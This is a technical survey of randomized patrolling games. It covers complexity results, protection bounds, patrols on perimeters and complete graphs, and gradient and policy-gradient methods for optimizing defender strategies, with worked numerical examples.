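Brázdil and colleagues put the gap at 1/n, as do Klaška and colleagues in their 2018 paper. Brázdil and colleagues argue that without a Hamiltonian cycle the attacker can gain this much by striking at the beginning, but this is not always true. On a line of three vertices, a defender who starts in the middle can visit all three in three moves by going to one end and then the other, so the attacker has to wait one move before striking. The conclusion is the same with either figure.

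The threshold is only 0.005 on a graph of 100 vertices, so this argument does not rule out a fast method that always comes within 0.05 of the best.

Brázdil and colleagues also give an algorithm that reaches any chosen accuracy. It uses the plans from their approximation proof, which describe the defender's next few moves.

1. List all plans whose probabilities are multiples of a small unit, which depends on ε.
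2. Add the plans to a pool one at a time, starting with those that protect their worst-protected target best.
3. After each addition, strike out every plan that no plans in the pool can consistently follow, and repeat until nothing changes.
4. If any plans are left, including one for the starting vertex, stop. Otherwise restore the pool and add the next plan.

The remaining plans form a patrol, because the defender can always move from one of them to another. With d as the longest attack duration, the running time is

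(d × n / ε)^O(d² × n²).

For three vertices, an attack duration of 2 and an error of 0.01, this is about 600³⁶, or 10¹⁰⁰, even without the constant in the exponent. The algorithm can in principle compute the value to any accuracy, but it is not practical.

### Deciding whether a perfect patrol exists

If a random patrol has a protection of 1, every route it might take stops every attack, so the defender could follow any one of those routes. Deciding whether a protection of 1 is possible therefore means deciding whether the defender can keep returning to every target t within d(t) steps forever. Ho and Ouaknine (2014), in *The Cyclic-Routing UAV Problem is PSPACE-Complete*, show that this problem is PSPACE-complete for drones that fly between targets with given flight times, even when there is only one drone.

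Polynomial memory is enough because the drone's position and the time since the last visit to each target describe the situation completely. A search can therefore explore the exponentially many situations while storing only a few at a time.

To show that the problem is as hard as any in PSPACE, Ho and Ouaknine start from a puzzle about logical formulas. A formula contains some true-or-false variables for today and some for tomorrow. The same formula has to hold on every day, and the values chosen for tomorrow become the next day's values for today. Deciding whether values exist that work for ever was already known to be PSPACE-complete. Ho and Ouaknine turn each such formula into a map for the drone, where one round of the patrol stands for one day:

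- The map has a section for each of today's variables, followed by one for each of tomorrow's. The drone can pass through a section in two ways, which stand for true and false.
- Each clause of the formula, meaning a condition such as "x is true or y is false", has its own vertex. The drone can reach it only by a short detour from a section that it passes in a way that makes the clause true.
- Each variable also has a left and a right checkpoint, which the drone passes once in tomorrow's section and once in today's. If it passes left then right on one day and right then left on the next, too much time goes by between its two visits to the left checkpoint. It therefore has to keep the value it chose.

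The deadlines are set so that the drone has no time to do anything else. A perfect patrol then exists exactly when the formula can hold forever. The repetition makes the problem so hard, since the same problem for a single tour with deadlines is only NP-complete.

Basilico and colleagues claimed in 2012 that the question was NP-complete. Their proof argued that if a perfect route exists, there is one that repeats after at most (longest attack duration) ÷ (shortest travel time) visits, which could be written down and checked quickly. Ho and Ouaknine refute this bound with an example that has four targets, A to D. The formula gives at most 10 visits, but the shortest perfect cycle has 11: D, C, A, B, A, C, D, A, C, B, A.

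They also describe maps on which the shortest cycle is exponentially long. The drone passes through a row of stages whose numbers of parallel branches are successive primes (2, 3, 5, 7, ...), and the deadlines force it to use the branches of each stage in rotation. With three stages, the route repeats after 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 passes. With ten stages, it repeats after about 6.5 billion passes, although the map has only 129 branches. A list of the drone's moves can therefore be too long to serve as the short proof that membership in NP requires. Since the problem is PSPACE-complete, no other kind of short proof exists unless NP equals PSPACE.

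This result concerns perfect patrols and implies little about nearly perfect ones. Brázdil and colleagues point out that the construction rules out fast methods only for errors that shrink exponentially with the number of vertices. The argument from Hamiltonian cycles starts from an easier problem but rules out fast methods for much larger errors.

### Closed perimeters

The defender can compute the best patrol quickly on some graphs, such as the closed perimeter that Agmon and colleagues study. At each step, their robots all continue in the same direction with probability p and otherwise all turn around, which takes one step. The robots stay equal distances apart because narrowing one gap would widen another, and an attack in a wider gap is harder to detect.

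Every gap looks the same, so the calculation covers only one, with g segments between two neighbouring robots. It has two stages.

1. For each segment, compute the capture probability as a function of p. A state consists of a segment and the direction in which the robots face, and one more state stands for detection. It is simplest to hold the robots still and let the attacked segment move towards or away from them. A table of the 2g + 1 states, multiplied by itself once for each step of the attack, gives a polynomial in p for each segment. Agmon and colleagues put the work at about d × g² operations, where d is the attack duration.
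2. Find the p at which the lowest of the g curves is highest. This p lies at the peak of one curve, at a crossing of two curves, or at an end of the range, so there are only finitely many points to compare.

Suppose that there are three segments between neighbouring robots and that an attack takes two steps. A robot reaches the segment directly ahead of it with probability p and the one after that with probability p². The third segment lies directly behind the next robot, which can reach it only by turning round and then moving, with probability (1 − p) × p. The protection is the smallest of these three probabilities, and it is greatest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4.

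Agmon and colleagues prove that this is the best patrol with a single fixed p. In this example, robots that turn together cannot do better even if they remember their past. Let q₁, q₂, … be their probabilities of turning after one turn in a row, after two, and so on. To protect the segment behind them with probability v, they need

qⱼ × (1 − qⱼ₊₁) ≥ v for every j.

If v were more than 1/4, each q would have to be smaller than the one before by at least a fixed amount, so the values would eventually fall below zero.

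*Optimal Patrol of a Perimeter* gives an exact formula for a different model, in which the defender sends out patrollers at an average rate λ and each walks once round the perimeter. A patroller who passes an attack detects it with probability β. On average, λd patrollers pass during an attack of length d. Detecting an attack twice is no better than detecting it once, so the defender wants the number of patrollers who pass to vary as little as possible. If λd is 3.2, the ideal is for three patrollers to pass with probability 0.8 and four with probability 0.2.

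Sending patrollers at equal intervals does not achieve this, because an attacker who strikes just after one has passed meets only three. The defender instead divides time into periods of length d. It sends three patrollers at fixed moments in each period, and with probability 0.2 an extra one at the start. Whenever an attack begins, it meets the three regular patrollers and has one chance of meeting an extra, which the attacker cannot foresee. With β = 1/2 the capture probability is

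1 − 0.8 × (1/2)³ − 0.2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.8875,

compared with 0.875 for equal intervals and 0.798 for patrollers who leave at completely random times. No schedule does better, even if the attacker sees nothing.

### A simple upper bound

To prove that a patrol is optimal, one needs an upper bound on what any patrol can achieve. Brázdil and colleagues derive such a bound from the attack durations alone.

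Suppose that a patrol on targets of equal worth has protection v. An attacker could choose a target t and a starting time in advance and ignore everything it sees. So in any d(t) successive steps, the defender must visit t with probability at least v, and must therefore make at least v visits on average. In the long run, the defender spends at least the share v/d(t) of its steps at t. These shares cannot add up to more than 1, so

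v ≤ 1 / (the sum over all targets of 1/d(t)).

For three targets with an attack duration of 2, the bound is 1/(3/2) = 2/3, while the true value against an attacker who sees the path is 0.618. The bound is higher partly because its derivation counts average visits, which is exact only if the defender never visits a target twice during one attack. The derivation also assumes an attacker who does not watch the patrol, and against such an attacker the defender can achieve 2/3.

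The same reasoning works for targets of unequal worth. If the attacker's best expected gain is z, the defender must visit each target t whose worth α(t) exceeds z with probability at least 1 − z/α(t) during an attack of duration d(t). The sum of (1 − z/α(t))/d(t) over these targets is then at most 1. For the three vertices with worths 2, 1 and 1 and an attack duration of 2, this gives z ≥ 0.4. Under the best patrol that draws every move from one fixed distribution, the attacker can gain 0.546, so the optimal value lies between 0.4 and 0.546.

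### Fully connected graphs

When the defender can go from any target to any other, Brázdil and colleagues build patrols out of smaller ones. If there are n targets with the same attack duration d, and d divides n, the defender splits the targets into d equal groups, visits the groups in rotation and picks one target at random on each visit. The defender then visits each target with probability d/n during any attack, which equals the upper bound.

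If d does not divide n, the defender sets aside the targets left over and mixes two patrols. Suppose there are five targets, A to E, and an attack takes three steps. One patrol rotates through A, B and C. The other has three steps in which to cover D and E, so it visits D, then E, then one of the two at random. At each step the defender follows the second patrol with probability p and the first with probability 1 − p:

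| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With probability 1 − p | A | B | C |
| With probability p | D | E | D or E |

The capture probability is 1 − p at A, B and C. At D and E it is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − p/2), because the defender has two chances to catch the attacker, with probabilities p and p/2. The two capture probabilities are equal when p² − 5p + 2 = 0, so p is about 0.438 and the protection is 0.562. The upper bound is 0.6, and the uniform patrol achieves 0.488.

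The general procedure keeps splitting either the targets or the steps until one number divides the other, much as Euclid's algorithm does to find the greatest common divisor. Each split of the targets adds one unknown and one equation. The work depends on the number of splits and hardly at all on the number of targets. Brázdil and colleagues give an example with about 7 × 10¹⁷ targets that needs only 30 equations, which a computer solves in a fraction of a second. A mathematical program with an unknown for every target would be too large to store. The resulting protection is 0.0524747, against an upper bound of 0.0524786.

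If the attack durations differ, the procedure solves each group of targets with the same duration and then mixes the groups so that all targets are equally protected. The result is provably optimal if every duration divides the number of targets that have it, as in the five-vertex game. It is also optimal if all attacks take two steps. Brázdil and colleagues conjecture that it is optimal whenever all attacks take equally long.

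The defender does not need every connection between targets. With six targets and an attack duration of 3, it can divide the targets into three pairs and move only from each pair to the next, which uses 12 of the 36 possible moves. For games in which every attack duration divides the number of targets with that duration, Brázdil and colleagues prove that a sparser graph is as good as the complete one if and only if it contains the corresponding pattern of moves. Checking for the pattern is NP-complete even if all attacks take three steps, but it takes polynomial time if they all take two.

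### Complete graphs, stars and lines without memory

The rotation through equal groups needs no memory, because each target belongs to one group and the current vertex determines which group comes next. Duan, Paccagnan and Bullo (2020) show in *Stochastic Strategies for Robotic Surveillance as Stackelberg Games* that it is the best memoryless patrol on a complete graph when d divides n. They also show that the uniform patrol always achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best memoryless protection.

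They then solve the star, a central vertex with n − 1 others around it, like rooms off a hall. The best memoryless defender never stays put and chooses each room with equal probability. During an attack of d steps it makes d/2 such choices, rounded down, so its protection is

1 − (1 − 1/(n − 1))^(d/2, rounded down).

For three rooms and an attack duration of 4, the formula gives 5/9. This case is the three-vertex game at half speed, and a defender with memory can reach 0.618 with the odd-even patrol. For an attack duration of 6, the formula gives 0.70, but the defender in Kůr and colleagues' example stops every attack by visiting the rooms in turn. The solution is therefore the best patrol only for a defender who cannot remember which room it has just left.

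On a line, the attacker does best to strike one end when the defender is at the other. Duan and colleagues propose that the optimal patrol goes left or right with equal probability at every inner vertex. Their proof uses the fact that swapping the probabilities of going left and right at every inner vertex does not change the defender's protection. If there is only one best patrol, the swap must leave it unchanged, so all these probabilities must be 1/2.

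Duan and colleagues could prove that there is only one best patrol only for lines of three vertices and for the shortest attack durations that give the defender any chance. For two other cases, they drew 27,000 random patrols and found none as good as theirs. This is weak evidence, since better patrols could be a very small fraction of all possible patrols.

For four vertices and an attack duration of 5, the symmetric patrol has a protection of 7/16, or about 0.44. If the attack takes one step longer, a patroller who walks back and forth stops every attack, but this requires memory.

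### Measuring the distance from the best patrol

For a general graph, the simple bound is often too weak to be useful, because it assumes that the defender can move between any two targets in one step. In 2018, Klaška and colleagues published a bound that takes the graph into account. Their attacker waits until the defender reaches a chosen vertex u, watches up to ℓ more steps, and must strike by then. This is a finite game, which a linear program can solve:

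- The defender chooses at random among all walks from u that are long enough to cover the delay and the longest attack.
- The attacker chooses among all plans that say, for each walk it might see during the delay, whether to wait or which target to strike.

A real attacker can always play this way, so the attacker's expected gain in the finite game is a lower bound on its gain in the full game. As ℓ grows, the bound approaches the true value.

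The bound on protection may not improve immediately as ℓ increases. For the three-vertex game, it equals the simple bound of 2/3 at ℓ = 0, 1 and 2, and first drops at ℓ = 3. This is because the defender can plan its moves so that every target has a capture probability of 2/3 at the start and after each of its first two moves, but it cannot also do so after the third.

The vertex u must be one to which the defender has to keep returning. Klaška and colleagues start with the most valuable targets, then add every target worth more than the current bound on the defender's payoff, which they define as the largest worth minus the attacker's expected gain. They also add vertices that lie on every path between these targets. They should instead compare each target's worth with the attacker's gain, because an attacker can gain a target's full worth if the defender never visits it. In their tests the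 defender's payoff is always more than half the largest worth, so this error does no harm there.

Their first test uses a building with 28 rooms, each worth between 1 and 940. The attack duration is 15, which in this paper includes the vertex where the defender stands when the attack begins. By the bound at ℓ = 3, the attacker can gain at least 260 against any patrol. The best patrol they found, by gradient search with six memory values per room, lets the attacker gain 266. The simple bound for unequal worths gives a minimum of only about 57.

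The computation grows exponentially with the delay. Even with two choices at each step, there are 131,072 walks for ℓ = 3 in this building, and each further step at least doubles that number. The program did not finish in reasonable time for ℓ = 4. The method works best on sparse graphs, such as those of corridors and streets.

Klaška and colleagues repeated the comparison on eleven other buildings with 15 to 50 rooms. The table shows the first building, the largest building, and the buildings with the largest and smallest relative gaps.

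| Rooms | Largest worth | Attacker's gain against the patrol found | Lower bound for any patrol | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 940 | 265.6 | 260.0 | 2.2% |
| 24 | 635 | 232.1 | 225.6 | 2.9% |
| 45 | 996 | 363.1 | 360.0 | 0.9% |
| 50 | 973 | 300.2 | 294.5 | 1.9% |

Klaška and colleagues report the defender's payoff, and on that scale the gaps look smaller, between 0.5% and 1.6%. Part of each gap may come from the bound, so the patrols may be even closer to optimal than the table shows. All twelve buildings have the same rectangular layout with random target values, and they expect that wider tests would find graphs where their search does badly.

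## Gradient ascent on the exact value of a patrol

Klaška and colleagues found the patrols for their twelve buildings by gradient ascent. The method starts from some patrol, computes the gradient of its protection, shifts the move probabilities slightly in the direction that raises the protection fastest, and repeats until no small change raises it further.

When the defender's memory has a fixed size, a patrol's protection is the smallest of finitely many polynomials in the move probabilities. The Montreal cash machine problem, with four memory values per machine, has 4,896 probabilities and 88,128 polynomials, one for each pair of an edge between states and a target. A computer can evaluate and differentiate all of them without simulating a patrol.

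### One step on three vertices

In the earlier example with three equal targets and an attack duration of 2, the defender stays put with probability s and otherwise moves at random. At s = 0.2, the capture probability is (1 + s²)/2 = 0.52 at the vertex the defender has just left and (1 − s)(3 + s)/4 = 0.64 at each of the other two. The protection is the smaller value, 0.52. Its derivative with respect to s is s = 0.2, which is positive, so the defender should raise s.

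Suppose that each step adds half the slope to s:

| s | Attack on the vertex just left | Attack on another vertex | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.520 | 0.640 | 0.520 |
| 0.3 | 0.545 | 0.578 | 0.545 |
| 0.45 | 0.601 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| 0.3375 | 0.557 | 0.553 | 0.553 |

The step from 0.3 to 0.45 lowers the protection, so the program goes back to 0.3 and halves the step until the protection rises. This takes two halvings and gives s = 0.3375. Further steps approach s = 1/3, where both capture probabilities are 5/9. Their slopes there are 1/3 and −2/3, so any change in s makes one of the two attacks more likely to succeed, and the ascent stops.

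The protection has a kink at s = 1/3 because a different attack becomes the worst one there. Near a smooth peak the slope shrinks to zero, which shortens the steps automatically, but near a kink it doesn't, so the program has to shorten them itself. With thousands of probabilities, the best patrol usually lies where many attacks tie for worst.

### Following several attacks at once

If the search follows only the worst attack, it can zigzag across a kink. Klaška and colleagues illustrate this in their 2018 paper with two attacks whose gains are −9x − y and 9x − y. The defender wants to lower the larger gain. When x is negative, the first gain is larger, and moving in the direction (9, 1) lowers it fastest. But this is almost the direction in which the second gain rises fastest. The search soon crosses x = 0, where the second gain becomes the larger one, and then turns back. It makes little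 progress in y, although raising y lowers both gains.

They recommend adding the gradient of the other attack with a weight of 0.9, which gives the direction (0.9, 1.9). The second gain rises along this direction, since 9 × 0.9 − 1.9 = 6.2, although they write that both gains fall. Both fall only if the weight is above 0.976. Equal weights give the correct direction, (0, 2).

The rule they use in their program is better than the example. It includes every attack whose gain is within ε of the largest, where ε is 3% of the highest worth, and gives it the weight

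1 − (its distance from the largest gain)/ε.

Two attacks that are nearly tied therefore get nearly equal weights. The program checks whether each step raises the exact protection. If it doesn't, the program halves the step, up to ten times, and then stops.

This slightly reduces accuracy. The three-vertex family has six attacks on other vertices and only three on the vertex just left. Near the optimum, the six can outweigh the three and move s in the wrong direction, so the search may stop as early as s = 0.31, with a protection of 0.548 instead of 0.556.

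Averaging the lowest few capture probabilities is a cruder way to soften the minimum, and it can do more harm. John, Hughes and colleagues (2023), who wrote the robot patrol planner *RoSSO*, found that with one robot the search converged faster if it maximised the average of the four lowest. On the three vertices, that average is 0.5625 for the patrol that never stays put and 0.5556 for the uniform patrol, so the search would prefer the patrol that never stays put, which has a protection of only 1/2. The distortion is probably smaller in the San Francisco example that John and colleagues solve, because there the four entries come from 144 instead of nine.

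### Keeping the probabilities valid

The move probabilities at each state must lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. A capture probability is a sum over paths, so a program that treated the move probabilities as independent would raise all of them. Klaška and colleagues report that ignoring this dependence gives poor results in practice.

Their own method chooses one move at each state as the pivot. The other probabilities change freely, and the pivot's probability makes up the difference. (They print the pivot's change as 1 minus the sum of the other changes, but it has to be minus that sum to keep the total at 1.) *Regstar* clips every number to the range from 0 to 1, divides by the total, and includes this division in the derivative. *RoSSO* does the same but takes absolute values instead of clipping. Kůr and colleagues' method uses softmax, a formula that turns any list of numbers into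 probabilities.

These methods lead the search in different directions. Suppose the defender goes to A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the raw derivatives of the capture probability are 1, 0 and 2. The table shows the resulting changes, scaled so that B loses 1:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivot at A | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Pivot at C | −0.50 | −1 | +1.50 |
| Division by the total | −0.16 | −1 | +1.16 |
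| Softmax | +0.86 | −1 | +0.14 |

All four raise the capture probability, but the pivot method's result depends on an arbitrary choice of pivot. With softmax, the probability of C rises only a little, although C has the highest derivative, because the formula multiplies each change by the current probability. A softmax search is therefore slow to return to a move whose probability has fallen close to zero.

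Softmax also never produces a probability of exactly 0, so a patient attacker who sees the next edge can wait for a wrong turn that the defender takes once in a thousand times. In their 2022 paper, Klaška and colleagues therefore set very small probabilities to 0 before they score a patrol. The 2018 program deletes any move whose probability falls below 0.01, because such probabilities tend towards negative values and block further progress. It never restores a deleted move, so it cannot correct an early mistake.

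### The backward search

*Regstar*'s backward search from each target computes the capture probabilities and their gradients together. It uses a heap, a data structure that always returns its smallest entry first. Each entry holds a state, the travel time from that state to the target, and the combined probability of the paths it represents.

1. Put the target into the heap with time 0 and probability 1.
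2. Take out all entries with the shortest time, and add up those that belong to the same state.
3. For each road into such a state, add the road's travel time to the entry's time. If the total is within the attack duration, add the entry's probability to the capture probability for an attack that begins as the defender sets out along this road.
4. Multiply the entry by the probability that the defender takes the road, and put the result into the heap for the state where the road starts.
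5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the heap is empty.

If the road starts at the target, the program also multiplies by the chance that the defender misses the attack there, which is 0 if detection is perfect.

Suppose the road between A and B takes 1 minute, the one between B and C takes 2 minutes, and the one between A and C takes 3 minutes. At each vertex, the defender chooses between the other two with equal probability. An attack on A takes 6 minutes.

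| Time to A | State | Probability | Added to the capture probability when the defender sets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1 | from B to A: 1; from C to A: 1 |
| 1 | B | 0.5 | from A to B: 0.5; from C to B: 0.5 |
| 3 | C | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | from A to C: 0.75; from B to C: 0.75 |
| 5 | B | 0.375 | from A to B: 0.375 |

The direct road from C to A and the route through B both take 3 minutes, so the search merges them into one entry and extends them together. The attacker's best response is to strike A when the defender leaves C for B, which gives a capture probability of 0.5.

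Klaška and colleagues state that the running time grows in proportion to

|T| × |E|² × Λ × (|E| + log(|E| × Λ)),

where |T| is the number of targets, |E| the number of edges between states, and Λ the number of different travel times. This grows like the cube of the number of edges. The loops of the algorithm suggest only the square, because each entry carries one derivative for each edge and the search uses each edge once per travel time.

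Later timings agree with the square. Brázdil, Klaška and colleagues (2022) measured the gradient computation in *On-the-fly Adaptation of Patrolling Strategies in Changing Environments*, on an office building with two floors:

| Memory values per vertex | *Regstar* | Reverse mode |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 s | 0.004 s |
| 4 | 10.2 s | 0.014 s |
| 6 | 57.4 s | 0.033 s |
| 8 | 186.3 s | 0.060 s |

When the number of memory values rises from two to eight, the number of edges grows 16-fold and *Regstar*'s time grows 291-fold. This is close to quadratic growth in the number of edges (16² = 256) and far from cubic growth (16³ = 4,096).

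The right-hand column shows their improvement. In reverse mode, the program computes the value while recording every operation, then goes through the record once from end to beginning. This one pass gives the derivatives of a single number with respect to all the probabilities, so the program must first combine the near-worst attacks into one number. Reverse mode is now standard in machine learning software.

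The 186-second figure probably applies only to patrols that still use nearly every edge. A full *Regstar* run on this building with eight memory values took 515 seconds on average, and *Regstar* skips edges whose probability has fallen to 0.

### Many random starts

The result of a search depends on where it begins. If the defender goes clockwise round the three vertices with probability q at each step, and attacks take 3 steps, the slope of the protection is 0 at q = 1/2. A search that begins there stays there, even though q = 1/2 gives less protection than any other q.

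Memory causes a similar problem. If all of the defender's memory values start with the same probabilities, normalisation and softmax give them the same gradient, so their probabilities stay equal and the memory stays useless. The programs therefore start from random probabilities, repeat the search many times and keep the best patrol.

Klaška and colleagues first compared *Regstar* with their 2018 method. They placed ten targets at random on square grids with sides of 4 to 9, made five graphs for each size, and measured distances along the grid lines. Both programs improved the same 50 random patrols on each graph, with a limit of 1,600 seconds. *Regstar* took about 100 to 200 seconds on every graph. The older method, which needs an extra vertex for every unit of distance, ran out of time on some graphs of side 7 and on all graphs of side 9. When both finished, their patrols were about equally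 good.

The 18 cash machines in Montreal were beyond the older method. For each memory size, *Regstar* ran from 100 random starts:

| Memory values per machine | Best value | Average value | Runs within 10% of the best | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 57 | 46% | 5 seconds |
| 2 | 75 | 70 | 83% | 79 seconds |
| 3 | 80 | 77 | 100% | 6 minutes |
| 4 | 81 | 79 | 100% | 21 minutes |

A patrol's value is the worth of the most valuable machine minus the attacker's expected gain. The machines are worth between 180 and 200, and one defender can't protect 18 scattered machines well, so the attacker expects to gain at least 99 even against the best patrol.

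Good patrols are harder to find in office buildings. In the building with ten offices, where an attack takes exactly as long as a perfect tour, Klaška and colleagues made 500 runs for each memory size. The table starts at four memory values, the fewest with which any run found a perfect patrol. The last column shows how long repeated runs would take to give a 95% chance of finding one, based on the success rates and average times they report.

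| Memory values per vertex | Runs that found a perfect patrol | Time per run | Time for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2% | 20 seconds | 83 minutes |
| 5 | 5.0% | 37 seconds | 36 minutes |
| 6 | 12.2% | 73 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 7 | 11.8% | 107 seconds | 43 minutes |
| 8 | 8.6% | 119 seconds | 67 minutes |

The search is fastest with six memory values. Extra memory gives the search more ways to reach a perfect patrol but makes each run slower. Choosing the memory automatically, as Kůr and colleagues do, avoids testing each size.

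Brázdil and colleagues made each run more reliable. They replaced *Regstar*'s fixed schedule of step sizes with Adam, a machine-learning method that adjusts the step for each unknown according to its recent gradients. They also added random noise to the gradient and reduced it over time, which helps the search leave poor stopping points. On the two-floor building, they ran both programs 200 times for each memory size from one to eight. The new program's results lay close to the best value, while *Regstar*'s were widely spread. The new program's best patrol was also better, except at memory size eight, where the difference was negligible.

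### Teams of robots

John and colleagues tested *RoSSO* on 12 intersections in a police district of San Francisco. Driving times ranged from 1 to 9 minutes, and an attack took 9 minutes at every intersection. They penalised patrols that did not divide their time in proportion to local crime rates. The program uses automatic differentiation, so a user can change the objective without working out new derivatives by hand.

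They optimised three objectives, each from 100 random starts, and scored the three resulting patrols by their protection. The patrol that maximises protection reached 0.0975, the one that makes the time between visits as unpredictable as possible reached 0.020, and the one that minimises the mean hitting time reached about 0.00000001. *A First-Order Gradient Approach for the Connectivity Optimization of Markov Chains* (2024) also uses gradients to plan surveillance patrols, but it minimises the mean hitting time, with no attacker in the objective.

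The model behind *RoSSO*'s protection score allows a different attack duration at each vertex. John, Díaz-García and colleagues (2023) introduced this model in *A Stochastic Surveillance Stackelberg Game*, which also gives an exact solution on star graphs for a memoryless defender. For example, if three rooms off a hall have attack durations of 4, 4 and 8, the defender should choose them with probabilities 0.39, 0.39 and 0.22, which gives a protection of 0.63. Exact solutions like this could help test a search program.

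*RoSSO* also gives a method for choosing where to strengthen the defences. The method starts with no attack time anywhere and repeatedly adds a minute at the vertex with the lowest capture probability until the budget runs out. With the same total of 108 minutes in San Francisco, this raised the protection from 0.0975 to 0.102 and the average computing time from 3 to 17 seconds.

If several robots patrol independently, an attack succeeds only if all of them miss it, so the capture probability is 1 minus the product of their chances of missing it. The attacker sees where all the robots are, so with n vertices and R robots there are n^(R+1) capture probabilities to compute.

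| Robots | Capture probabilities | Average time per run | With a separate area for each robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 3.07 seconds | – |
| 2 | 1,728 | 10.9 seconds | 1.81 seconds |
| 3 | 20,736 | 174 seconds | 1.72 seconds |

For the last column, John and colleagues divided the district into areas by hand and planned one robot's patrol in each. This gave higher capture probabilities than the joint search, which could in principle have found the same patrols but stopped at worse ones with only ten random starts. They expect the joint search to do as well with enough starts.

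*RoSSO*'s score has another weakness when travel times differ, because it assumes the attacker strikes just as a robot leaves a vertex, without seeing where the robot is going. Suppose a robot at A goes to B, one minute away, or to C, nine minutes away, with equal probability. If the robot has not reached B after a little over a minute, a watching attacker knows it is on its way to C and can strike B. *Regstar* allows for this, because its attacker sees the next edge immediately.

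### Damage that grows with time

The same approach works for fires and other attacks whose damage grows until the defender's next visit. The defender then minimises the largest expected damage.

Minimising the average time between visits would not be enough. Klaška and colleagues compare two patrols of two targets that are one step apart. The first defender alternates between the targets, while the second stays where it is with probability 0.99 at each step. Both visit each target every two steps on average, but the second takes an average of 100 steps to reach the other target.

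Randomness and memory both help in this version. In another example, two targets, worth 1 and 2, are each one step from a middle vertex, on opposite sides of it.

| Patrol | Largest expected damage |
|---|---|
| Best fixed route | 8 |
| Best memoryless patrol, which goes to the cheaper target with probability 0.30 | 7.7 |
| Always to the dearer target after the cheaper one, otherwise at random | 6 |

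The program can differentiate the expected damage even though it is not a polynomial in the move probabilities. The program includes every attack that does at least 70% as much damage as the worst one, and gives more weight to attacks closer to the worst. It also penalises randomness slightly, to favour fixed routes where they are good enough. On graphs with up to 100 vertices and six memory values per vertex, one step took seconds.

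The results were worse on large airports. Klaška and colleagues tested airports with three terminals and equally valuable gates, and compared each patrol with the shortest tour of the gates. On an airport with 91 vertices, 60 of them gates, this tour takes 180 steps. The average patrol found in 30 runs allowed about 33% more damage than the tour, and the best allowed 20% more. They attribute this to the search getting stuck at random patrols that no small change can improve.

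### When the map changes

*Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* criticises Markov-chain patrols because they need a lot of advance computation, which any change in the environment makes useless. Brázdil and colleagues address this by computing a new patrol while the defender is still following the old one.

Speed alone does not solve it, because switching from one patrol to another can leave a gap. Suppose three targets form a triangle, each road takes two minutes and an attack takes six. A defender who walks clockwise from target 1 to 2 to 3 stops every attack. If the road closes in the direction from 2 to 3, walking anticlockwise also stops every attack. But suppose the attacker strikes target 3 as the defender leaves it, and the road closes while the defender is walking from 1 to 2. The defender reaches 2 four minutes after leaving 3, turns back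 and arrives at 3 after eight minutes, two minutes too late. Brázdil and colleagues call this a security hole and give an algorithm that computes an upper limit on its size.

To keep such holes small, they start the search from the old patrol, so that the new one resembles it. They tested this on 15 locations in central Vancouver, changing how much the targets were worth, how long the roads were, or which roads were open. For small changes, 50 steps from the old patrol did at least as well as 400 steps from a random patrol, with much smaller holes. Each step took 0.11 seconds, so 50 steps take under six seconds. Random starts found better patrols only after large changes in road lengths, and the holes were then very large.

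If the old patrol still works on the new map, the defender can also switch at random, changing to the new patrol with a small probability κ at each vertex. An attacker who cannot predict the switch can hardly exploit it. In the Vancouver tests with changed target values, this can bring the hole arbitrarily close to 1.2, on a scale where the best targets are worth about 100.

The drawback is that the switch is slow. Because an attack takes 64 units of time, the formula in Brázdil and colleagues' theorem requires κ to be about 0.00016 to bring the hole within 1 of this limit. Their bound on the expected time until the switch is then more than 6,000 times the longest journey. A larger κ may be enough in practice, because the formula allows for a switch in every unit of time, while the defender can switch only when it reaches a vertex.

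### What the computed value guarantees

Noise, weights and random starts affect only which patrol the search ends with. The program then rescores this patrol against every attack, which gives its exact protection against the attacker in the model, apart from rounding errors.

The patrol may still be only a local optimum, far from the best. Klaška and colleagues write that current methods often miss the best patrol, and their own results show this. In the office building with three floors, the best value found in 200 runs fell from 55 to 53 when they increased the memory from six values to seven, even though the best possible value cannot fall, because the defender can ignore the extra memory. With six values, only one of the 200 runs came within 10% of the best.

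Unless the patrol stops every attack, only an upper bound can show how much better another patrol might be. In the building with ten offices and four memory values, 100 runs would have had a 30% chance of missing the perfect patrol.

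## Policy gradients from simulated patrols

Computing the exact gradient requires a table of the defender's states and the probability of every move between them. When that table is too large to compute, or when nobody knows exactly how long the journeys take or how often a guard overlooks an intruder, a program can simulate many patrols and estimate the gradient from their outcomes. This is a kind of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards of its own trials. Kůr and colleagues assume in their exact method that both players know the environment fully, and they leave partly known environments to reinforcement learning.

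### The estimator

Suppose first that the attack is fixed. Let θ be the list of numbers that determine the defender's move probabilities. Let p(w) be the probability that the defender walks route w during the attack, and let r(w) be 1 if that route stops the attack and 0 if it does not. The capture probability is

J = the sum of p(w) × r(w) over all routes w.

Only p depends on θ, so the gradient ∇J is the sum of r(w) × ∇p(w). The gradient of a logarithm is ∇log p(w) = ∇p(w)/p(w), which turns this sum into

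∇J = the sum of p(w) × r(w) × ∇log p(w).

The right-hand side is the average of r(w) × ∇log p(w) over routes that the defender walks at random. A program can therefore simulate a batch of patrols, compute the product for each one and take the average. This method is called REINFORCE.

The probability of a route is the product of the defender's move probabilities and the probabilities of any chance events, such as delays. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the terms for chance events drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on θ. The program therefore only has to compute how θ affects the probabilities of the moves the defender made. The defender's strategy can be a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers, because standard software computes the gradient of its output.

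The estimate is noisy, as the three equal targets show. Let the attack duration be 2 and let the defender stay put with probability s = 0.2. Each time the defender stays, ∇log p gains 1/s = 5, and each time it moves, it loses 1/(1 − s) = 1.25. If the attacker strikes the vertex the defender has just left, a simulated patrol can end in three ways:

| The defender | Probability | r(w) | Estimate of the slope |
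|---|---|---|---|
| stays at once | 0.20 | 1 | 5 |
| goes away and comes back | 0.32 | 1 | −2.5 |
| goes away and does not come back | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |

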